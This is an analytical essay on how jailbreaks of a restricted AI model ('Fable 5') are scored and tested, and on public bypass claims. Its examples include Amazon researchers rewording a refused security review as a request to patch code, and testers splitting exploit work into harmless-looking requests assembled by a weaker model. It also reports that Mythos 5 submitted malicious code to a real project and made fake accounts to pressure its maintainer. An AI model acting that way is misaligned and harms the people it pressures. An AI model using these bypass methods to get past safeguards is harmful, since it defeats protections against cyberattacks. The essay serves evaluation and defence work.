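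Abilities also spread between models from the same company. In the Firefox test from the spring, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit less than 1% of the time. In Anthropic's September results on its Firefox 147 evaluation, Opus 5 succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 has its own cyber safeguards, so not everyone can freely use this ability, but within months a cheaper model had reached more than half the restricted model's success rate.

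A restriction that has expired may still have been useful. While it held, Glasswing partners could use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before most attackers had anything comparable. Restricting each new model gives defenders another such period, provided the model is clearly better at hacking than whatever people can download by then. But once every attacker has an ability, it would make little sense to keep blocking defenders from using it. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it lets Fable 5.1 users do source-code searches that it had restricted on Fable 5.

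### Whether the baseline test excuses too much

A jailbreak report contains particular outputs, but an attacker cares about what else the technique can do. Suppose a careful researcher demonstrates a new jailbreak on Log4Shell because the flaw is old and harmless to discuss. If assessors score only that output, they will find zero gain and stop before asking whether the same wording would uncover an unknown flaw.

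Anthropic's definition of capability gain refers to the jailbreak technique rather than to a particular output, so a grader who followed it closely would try the jailbreak on harder tasks before scoring it zero. The company's own testing relies on this distinction. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 on exploits for publicly documented flaws, and nearly all of these would score zero if only the output counted. Such tests are informative only if success on an old flaw suggests success on a new one.

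A second problem is that a weaker model able to find the same flaw may be slower or less reliable, or unable to search ten thousand programs in a weekend. According to Mitchell, the scale counts a large saving of expertise, time or money as a gain. Testing only whether another model could produce the answer would miss that saving.

The severity rating also depends on which models are in the baseline. When Anthropic assessed the Amazon report that led to Fable 5's suspension, most of its comparison models were its own. Including them is reasonable if attackers can use those models in the same way. But it also lets a developer lower the rating for a jailbreak of its best model by selling weaker models with looser safeguards. Similarly, if five companies each release a model that will write the same exploit, each can cite the other four to rate its own failure at zero, even though attackers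 are worse off only if all five fix it.

The baseline test is still useful. Without it, a tutorial example and a new way into millions of servers could receive the same rating, and the people who handle reports would waste their time. A zero is a good reason not to suspend a model immediately, but the jailbreak still merits investigation.

### Adding narrow jailbreaks together

An attack has several stages, and an attacker can use a different jailbreak for each. A set of narrow jailbreaks that together cover every stage might therefore replace a universal one, though it would be harder to use. If an attack has five stages and each jailbreak works 80% of the time, the chance that all five work on the first attempt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attacker can retry, but each retry creates more traffic for the developer to notice, and the developer can stop the attack by blocking any one of the five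 jailbreaks.

The attacker may not need ten, however. Other models can handle the ordinary stages, so the attacker needs Fable only for the stages where it is better. If there is only one such stage, one narrow jailbreak is enough. Such a jailbreak scores low for breadth on the CJS scale, and a grader can raise its level if it is more dangerous in combination with other open findings. But the developer can't account for combinations with jailbreaks the attacker has kept private.

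Trajectory Labs came close to showing this in practice. Its testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that none of the 11 broke its policy. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as fixes, tests for those fixes and small utilities. None of these requests included the target or the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

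Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, all with help from a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from components Fable produced. In the fourth, against Log4Shell, Fable wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

Every request was permissible, so in a sense there was no jailbreak. Whether there was a bypass depends on how much Fable's pieces contributed. Testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same human help, but none of Fable's work. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but this is a prediction rather than a result. If it's right, the four exploits don't show a bypass of the restriction. If it's wrong, the testers used permitted requests to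 build something restricted, and a classifier that sees one innocent conversation at a time would have great difficulty stopping them. Anthropic's slower analysis of traffic across many requests would have a better chance.

### Developers as judges of their own failures

Anthropic judged these 11 cases itself and had an interest in the verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have every incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. A written record of a serious jailbreak might also help someone who later sues for negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He reports that the developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute the severity and decide alone when to fix anything.

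Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS scale and want other developers to join in, since a published rubric is much easier to challenge than a secret one. They would add an appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overruling. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, modelled on the centre that has coordinated disclosures of software flaws since 1988.

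They also credit Anthropic for its reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which researchers can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, so someone who thinks Anthropic scored a finding too low can eventually say so in public. Under Anthropic's separate bounty programme for chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks, participants need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed.

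Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same worry about ownership and favours moving the scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. CNAS would have the US government do the assessing, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Government officials have biases too, since they would take much of the blame for an attack they failed to prevent but suffer little of the harm from an unnecessary shutdown.

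Resilient Cyber also argues that a jailbreak score should take account of where the model is running and what it can reach. This criticism draws on experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. For years US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A federal directive has since replaced that approach. The model's surroundings matter less than they might seem to for a restricted launch, because an attacker who misuses Fable usually brings their own tools and picks their own target. The bigger omission is that none of the four CJS axes covers whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, although in June Anthropic gave active attacks on power grids and banks as an example of what would trigger its fastest response.

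Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft and concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. It doesn't appear to have published a revision. Its system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses the same four axes and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.

In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The September statement rules out less, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is not only universal but also easy to discover and weaponize. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to build might not qualify. For Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks, Anthropic gave its reasons in prose but published no score on any of the four axes.

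## Testing whether the restricted capability was recovered

A screenshot of Fable 5 answering a forbidden request shows, at most, that a safeguard failed once. It doesn't show that the jailbreak gave the user the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5. To find that out, a tester has to give the same tasks to the jailbroken model, Mythos 5, and the best model that anyone can use freely.

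### What a tester has to check

If someone claims to have a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 write working exploits, the tester should first confirm that Fable 5 wrote them, not the fallback model. A full session log that includes any fallback notices is good evidence, and Anthropic's server records would be better. Asking the model its name doesn't show which model wrote the exploits, because a model can get its own name wrong.

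The exploits also have to work. The tester can run each one against an isolated copy of the vulnerable program and see whether it breaks in. If the claim is about finding flaws, some of the test programs should have no flaw, because a jailbroken model that reports a flaw in every program would get a perfect score on a test made up only of flawed programs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a similar problem in very small networks that had learned to stop reporting one feature of their input. Restoring a single saved setting brought back real detection in some of the networks. Another simple change also made the reports return, but it failed on inputs that didn't contain the feature.

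The tester then needs tasks that nobody used while developing the jailbreak. Published hacking challenges are a risky choice because their solutions are often online. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) let a model browse the web during hacking tests but blocked every site they could find that had the solutions. A tester can also plant new flaws in private software, which gives tasks with known answers and puts no real system at risk. It also helps to give Fable 5 the same tasks without the jailbreak, because any task it completes that way wasn't restricted in the first place.

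Every model in the comparison should get the same tools, number of attempts and amount of human help. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI spent a lot of effort getting the most out of their own model but didn't do the same for its open-weight rivals. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those rivals could do. In a jailbreak test, the same mistake would set the baseline too low and make the jailbreak look more dangerous than it is.

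Anthropic ran the baseline comparison in June on the findings in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Eight models, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Those outputs apparently gave an attacker nothing new, but testing the technique on tasks that every model can do doesn't show how much of Mythos 5's lead it would recover.

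### Putting a number on it

A simple measure, made up here as an illustration and not taken from any published standard, expresses the result as a share of the gap between the freely available model and the unrestricted one:

share recovered = (J − B) / (U − B)

The share of the restricted capability recovered is the jailbroken model's gain over the best freely available model, divided by the unrestricted version's gain over that same model. Suppose the free model solves 45% of the tasks and the unrestricted version solves 80%, a gap of 35 points. A jailbroken model that solves 50% has recovered 5 of those points, or 14% of the gap. If it solves 74%, it has recovered 29 points, or 83%. A negative share means the attacker would have done better with the free model.

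If a jailbroken model scores 50%, an attacker could get nearly all of that performance from the baseline model without a jailbreak, even though the score is more than 60% of the unrestricted version's.

The share is very imprecise when there are few tasks. On 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true share could be from about −14% to 42%, even with exact values for B and U. A narrower gap between B and U widens this range, because the same error in J then covers more of the gap.

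An average score can also hide how many restricted tasks a jailbroken model can solve. Suppose both comparison models can solve 45 of the 100 tasks, only the unrestricted version can solve another 35, and neither can solve the remaining 20. A jailbroken model could score 50% by solving all 45 common tasks and 5 restricted ones. But jailbreaks can make a model perform worse overall, so it could also score 50% by solving 35 common tasks and 15 restricted ones. The formula gives 14% in both cases, but in the second the model has recovered 43% of the restricted tasks. Testers should therefore report the restricted tasks separately. Even a low share may be serious if the few restricted successes are exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software.

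Models can score well on some tests by guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge. A baseline score of 45% on such a test might therefore reflect no knowledge.

The score for U can be wrong too. If testers use the unrestricted version poorly, a mediocre jailbreak may seem to have recovered the full capability. Mythos 5 is unrestricted only in some areas, so it can supply U for hacking but not necessarily for other subjects.

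The share of challenges solved also doesn't show how many attempts were needed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many, but one attacking a live system would probably be caught long before then.

### How much ability a jailbreak costs the model

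A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported losses of up to 91% and found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much ability the model lost. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost no less ability than small ones. However, one simple attack caused no loss, so the tax isn't inherent in jailbreaking.

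In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a less comforting result for newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. Because the models would answer these questions without a jailbreak, the researchers could compare each model's score with and without one. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best-scoring one for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker would.

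The loss is the fraction of a model's normal score that disappears under a jailbreak, calculated as 1 − J/U, where J is the score with the jailbreak and U is the score without it. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text of the request, and weaker models often failed to work out the question, while stronger models usually understood it.

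The table gives the scores for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The last column applies the share-recovered formula to them, using Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Claude model, as a stand-in for the baseline.

| Benchmark | Score without a jailbreak | Average score with a jailbreak | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 72% |
| WMDP-Bio (weapons-related biology) | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% | 40% |
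| VCT (virology troubleshooting, text only) | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 57% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |
| CloningScenarios (planning the copying of DNA) | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% | 21% |

Most of the 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios. The average over the other four benchmarks is about 3.5%. The questions in CloningScenarios are long, and disguising them makes them far longer, which may explain the drop.

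The loss and the share recovered can give very different impressions. On WMDP-Bio the jailbreaks barely lowered Opus 4.6's score, but the share recovered is only 40% because the baseline model, Sonnet 4.5, already scored within 3.5 points of Opus 4.6. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Opus 4.5 scored 75.8% on CloningScenarios without any jailbreak, so using it as the baseline would make the share recovered there negative.

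An attacker, though, uses the jailbreak that gets past the safeguards with the least damage to the model's ability, not an average one. Zhu and colleagues report that most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the current classifiers, but that an automated attack evaded the classifiers then deployed with almost no loss of ability. They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful when they argue that it is safe to release. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing this, which makes it easier to believe.

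### Reasoning, long tasks and hacking

Jailbreaks lowered scores more when the model had to reason than when it only had to recall facts. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio. Thinking before answering raised scores by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but by only about 1 point on WMDP-Bio, so GPQA Diamond demands more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

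Guessing makes the losses look smaller than they are, especially for weak models. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should still get about 25%. Jailbreaks cut Haiku 4.5's score from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. The loss is 47% when only the part of the score above 25% is counted.

Jailbreaks lowered scores much more in a preliminary test of longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which it searched the web and delegated work to other copies of the model. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

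The estimate of a 40% loss could be too low or too high. Models that were supposed to keep their work disguised often slipped back into plain text, which a real monitor would probably have noticed. They might have lost even more if they had kept up the disguise throughout. But most of these jailbreaks were developed for single questions and answers, and an attacker who designed one for long tasks might lose much less.

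The study predates Fable 5, and FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 didn't measure any loss of ability. The trend suggests that a stronger model would keep more of its ability on similar questions. But breaking into a network is much more like the long tasks than like a quiz, and nobody has shown that losses in biology carry over to hacking.

### Suppressed ability and absent ability

If a jailbroken model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the jailbreak may not have brought the ability out. Fable 5 is an easy case because it shares its network with Mythos 5 and the ability is only suppressed. A failed jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore evidence about the safeguards or the jailbreak.

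For a model with no unrestricted version, researchers can try to bring out the ability by fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further. They mostly do this with open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune those too. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had Wallace and colleagues act as well-funded attackers and make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

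The results differed greatly between the two subjects. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it almost never refused and scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released model therefore already had much of that ability, although fine-tuning also taught it something. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

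The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges barely changed its score on harder ones, and it couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It usually failed for general reasons, such as giving up too soon or misusing its tools. The model seems to have largely lacked the ability, though the training set was small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The model dates from 2025, and today's models are far better at hacking.

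Developers can try to keep a model from learning an ability by leaving the relevant text out of its training data. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, with no noticeable effect on its biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues went further, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removing any document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. This took out about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

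Those models lacked the knowledge but did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A tester checking whether an ability is absent should therefore run the tasks with and without reference material.

Unlearning, which tries to remove an ability after training, has a weaker record. *Position* (2026) argues that the term should apply only if the finished model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the material. Most methods don't come close. In tests reported in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a common method cut the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of fine-tuning raised it to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the loss. A newer method did better, but after 100 steps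 the score was 58.4%, only about six points below the original.

Other work in 2026 has focused on the original training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, since dangerous text often appears in otherwise useful documents. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with repeated rounds of suppression during training, and measures how much computing an attacker needs to teach the model the ability again. That measure is useful because an attacker with enough data and money can eventually teach a model almost anything.

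How much hidden ability testers find also depends on the method they use. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on small models that researchers had deliberately made to underperform. On a model that hid its ability unless it received a password, five worked examples raised the score to 58%, while full fine-tuning raised it to only 28%. On a model suppressed in a different way, the worked examples reached 27% and fine-tuning reached 58%. A tester who tried only one of these methods could have concluded that one of the models lacked the ability. Failed attempts are good evidence that an ability is absent only if they include several quite different methods.

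The distinction also affects the choice of U. For OpenAI's Astra, the score should come from the version with fewer safeguards that approved defenders use, not from the separately trained GPT-6 Cyber.

### Who can run the test

An outside researcher with a subscription can measure J and B, which is enough to show whether a jailbreak gives an attacker more capability than freely available models do. Calculating the share of the restricted capability recovered also requires U, which the researcher can measure only with the developer's permission to use the unrestricted version.

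Government institutes have had the best access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received model configurations unavailable to the public, along with early safeguards and data about its classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running Mythos 5 in hacking evaluations in July 2026, so it could presumably have measured U for Fable 5.

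Such tests are themselves risky. AISI (2026) reports that during those evaluations, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No one was harmed, but the unrestricted version is the most dangerous model in the comparison, so access to it should probably depend on whether the tester can contain it.

The institute's access became less certain in September. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out before a release. Only US organisations received the model. AISI could still test the public Fable 5.1 after its release, but without Mythos 5.1 it couldn't measure what the safeguards were blocking. It also lost the chance to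 report problems before the launch, when they are easiest to fix.

Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them, according to sources cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The US government dropped the request in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Narayan warned, however, that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any such arrangement is permanent.

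Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June suspension and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's summary gives no scores, so nobody outside can calculate a recovered share from it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of Anthropic's system card for the November models, which include a report by the evaluator METR on Mythos 5.2's capabilities. An evaluation of the unrestricted model can supply U, but calculating the recovered share also requires running the same tasks on a jailbroken Fable.

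Groups without special access can only review the developer's published documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, but didn't test the models.

A researcher without access to Mythos could still run something close to a full test with Anthropic's help. They could write the tasks, keep them secret until the day of the test, and have Anthropic run them on Mythos and return every output. Anthropic would benefit from a high U, because it makes the recovered share look smaller. But the researcher could check U by running the returned exploits and counting how many work.

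## Claims that Claude Fable 5 was bypassed

Three claims have drawn most of the attention. Within 48 hours of the launch on 9 June 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced he had jailbroken Fable 5. By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had reported a way around its cyber safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. On 24 July, Pliny said he had a universal technique that worked on all major models and that he would withhold it.

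Evidence that a safeguard failed is quite different from evidence that someone obtained the blocked hacking ability, but much of the argument about these claims treats the first as proof of the second.

| Claim | Did a safeguard fail? | Did anyone obtain the restricted capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny, June | The trained refusals did; nobody has shown that the classifiers did | Nothing published suggests it |
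| Amazon, June | Yes, in a minor way | Not shown, and the tasks were too easy to tell |
| Pliny, July | Unknown | Unknown |

### Pliny's announcement in June

Pliny wrote on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents together, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. He said he got useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't treat as a secret.

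HEAL Security describes two of the screenshots. One showed how to make an illegal drug by a well-known route. The other showed the steps of a classic attack on a practice program with a deliberate flaw and its normal protections turned off. The second is hacking help at the level of an introductory course. Someone attacking a real system has to find a flaw and then defeat the protections, and a Mythos-class model is unusually good at those steps.

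Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Its reply made four points:

- Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs at all.
- The outputs it had produced contained only general information that was already public.
- Pliny's method coaxed the model into carrying on despite its refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and left the separate classifiers running.
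- A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

Anthropic is well placed to know the first of these, because its servers handle every request and every fallback. Outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which screenshots it meant. Pliny could easily have mistaken a fallback answer for one from Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers had trouble telling whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. Several independent organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Pliny was also running several agents at once, which made a fallback answer easier to miss.

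The second point is easy to believe for the two screenshots HEAL Security describes, since both cover material people have been publishing for decades.

In the third point, Anthropic concedes that Pliny got Fable 5 to keep going despite its trained refusals, which are one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic could deny that this was a jailbreak only because it defined a true jailbreak narrowly, as one that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June, Anthropic was using a wider definition. It wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, and that it expected many more like them. Anthropic may therefore have reclassified Pliny's result from "not a jailbreak" to "a minor jailbreak" without any new evidence about it.

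It is harder to say whether a classifier also failed. Under the scheme Anthropic published in July, exploit development is high-risk and the classifiers are supposed to block it, while education and widely known practices that schools teach are benign. An exploit for a practice program fits both descriptions, so if Fable 5 wrote that answer, the classifier either missed an exploit or correctly allowed educational material.

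Full session logs would settle most of this. Pliny could publish his, including any fallback notices, or Anthropic could list which model produced each screenshot. Neither seems to have published such records. Anthropic normally keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so the ordinary records of launch week would have expired around mid-July, though it may have saved the ones it investigated. Even complete logs would show only which model answered, not whether Pliny had recovered restricted capability. None of the publicly described examples comes close to a task that only Mythos 5 can do.

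Some writers nevertheless treated the question as settled. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction meant to stop Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is a fair summary only if "bypassed" means that someone got an answer the safeguards should have stopped. Hall, of the bug bounty programme 0DIN, went further and named Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the model's suspension. Anthropic attributes the suspension to the Amazon report. It spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, so it should know which report led to the suspension, though the publicity around Pliny may well have made officials more willing to act.

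### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed public account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling software flaws. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked what she thought. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

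By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus for a security review of this code, and Fable 5 refused. It complied when they told the models to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a common way to test a patch is to run an exploit against the program before and after installing the patch. If the exploit succeeds the first time and fails the second, the patch works.

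The refusal and the compliance are hard to reconcile. A model can't repair a flaw without locating it, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) also points out in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use this process to spot flaws. The attacker would need the source code, which rules out a lot of commercial software, but much of the internet runs on code that anyone can read.

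Anthropic's July scheme puts the steps of the test into three categories: fixing simple flaws is benign, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, and writing exploits is high-risk dual use. If Fable 5 wrote the one exploit demonstration much as Anthropic describes, the classifiers should have stopped it under those rules. Anthropic nevertheless called the episode a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

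Anthropic's first account was also slightly too reassuring. On 12 June, it said it had seen a demonstration of the technique finding "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and did not mention an exploit. Moussouris's description includes planted flaws, which are new by design. They are a better test because the model can't have read about them during training. They may still have been simple, and Anthropic says everything it saw was simple.

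### The suspension and the return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 15 June | Moussouris's account and an open letter against the controls become public |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
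| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and until then the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the matter with the White House by phone. It was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. (Amazon's cloud division sells access to Fable 5, so it had an ordinary business reason to look.)

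CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives the government's reasoning. The claims from Amazon and another researcher reportedly alarmed officials, who concluded that if people in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. Foreign intelligence services could surely think of the technique without Amazon's report, since rewording a refused request is the first thing most people would try. How much they would gain from it depends on what they could already do without Fable 5.

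The controls are poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", had inflamed tensions and may have helped bring about the controls. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes another passage from Axios, in which a source says that an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy" might be enough to resolve the dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision at all. Lifting the controls doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless either, because by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its models.

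### Moussouris's case against the controls

Moussouris argues that nothing in the report was a bypass. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm it works. She says no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She adds that other capable models have it too, including foreign and open-weight ones that American export controls can't restrict.

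Moussouris has seen this kind of rule go wrong before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Her conclusion suits the company that showed her the report, but there are reasons to trust her description of it. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her account of the test is also specific enough that Amazon could correct it if it were wrong, and Amazon doesn't appear to have done so.

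Her account is also consistent with a safeguard failure. She shows that the second request was legitimate, but Fable 5 had refused the first one, which called for much the same work, so either the refusal or the compliance was a mistake. Anthropic's safety margin explains the inconsistency fairly well. On that explanation, the classifier blocked a request that was probably harmless, and the researchers found a wording that it allowed.

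About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. By Moussouris's account, her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their signatures are weak evidence of what its researchers found. They know more about what other models can do, because they use those models at work. The letter says that GPT-5.5, recent Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 can review code for flaws in a similar way.

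The letter goes too far when it says that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at both than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the letter were right, there would have been little point in restricting Mythos. Anthropic's later test on Firefox also supports a difference, since Mythos 5 wrote working exploits far more often than Opus 5, a newer model. The argument that other models can do the same is much stronger for the easy flaws in the Amazon report than for hacking in general.

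### Why the Amazon report can't show what the technique was worth

Anthropic's main evidence is its own comparison, in which weaker models matched the results in the report. Anthropic also wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is probably true of what the researchers tried, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if they had asked it to fix code containing a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find.

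The classifier might have intervened at that point, because it screens answers as well as requests, and an answer that explains an obscure and dangerous flaw may look more suspicious than a routine patch. But the request would have looked just as innocent, and the code just as ordinary. Nobody has published a result showing whether the classifier would have intervened.

In the missing experiment, a tester would plant flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, ask the June version of Fable 5 to fix the code, and count how many it repaired. Anthropic presumably still has the old classifier and could run this today. Amazon's researchers came close by giving their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, but Moussouris doesn't report how the three compared. If the flaws were easy, all three models would probably have done well, and comparing them wouldn't show whether Fable 5 had been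 bypassed.

HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted a statement, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, that appears to be Amazon's. It describes the most important aim of the safeguards as keeping adversaries from "deep vulnerability research". Nothing made public about the report shows Fable 5 doing research of that depth.

On the available evidence, a safeguard failed. Fable 5 did work that it had refused when the request was worded differently, and it produced an exploit demonstration that it should have withheld under Anthropic's rules. The researchers did not demonstrate any restricted capability, and it is still unknown whether their technique could have reached one.

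### The replacement classifier

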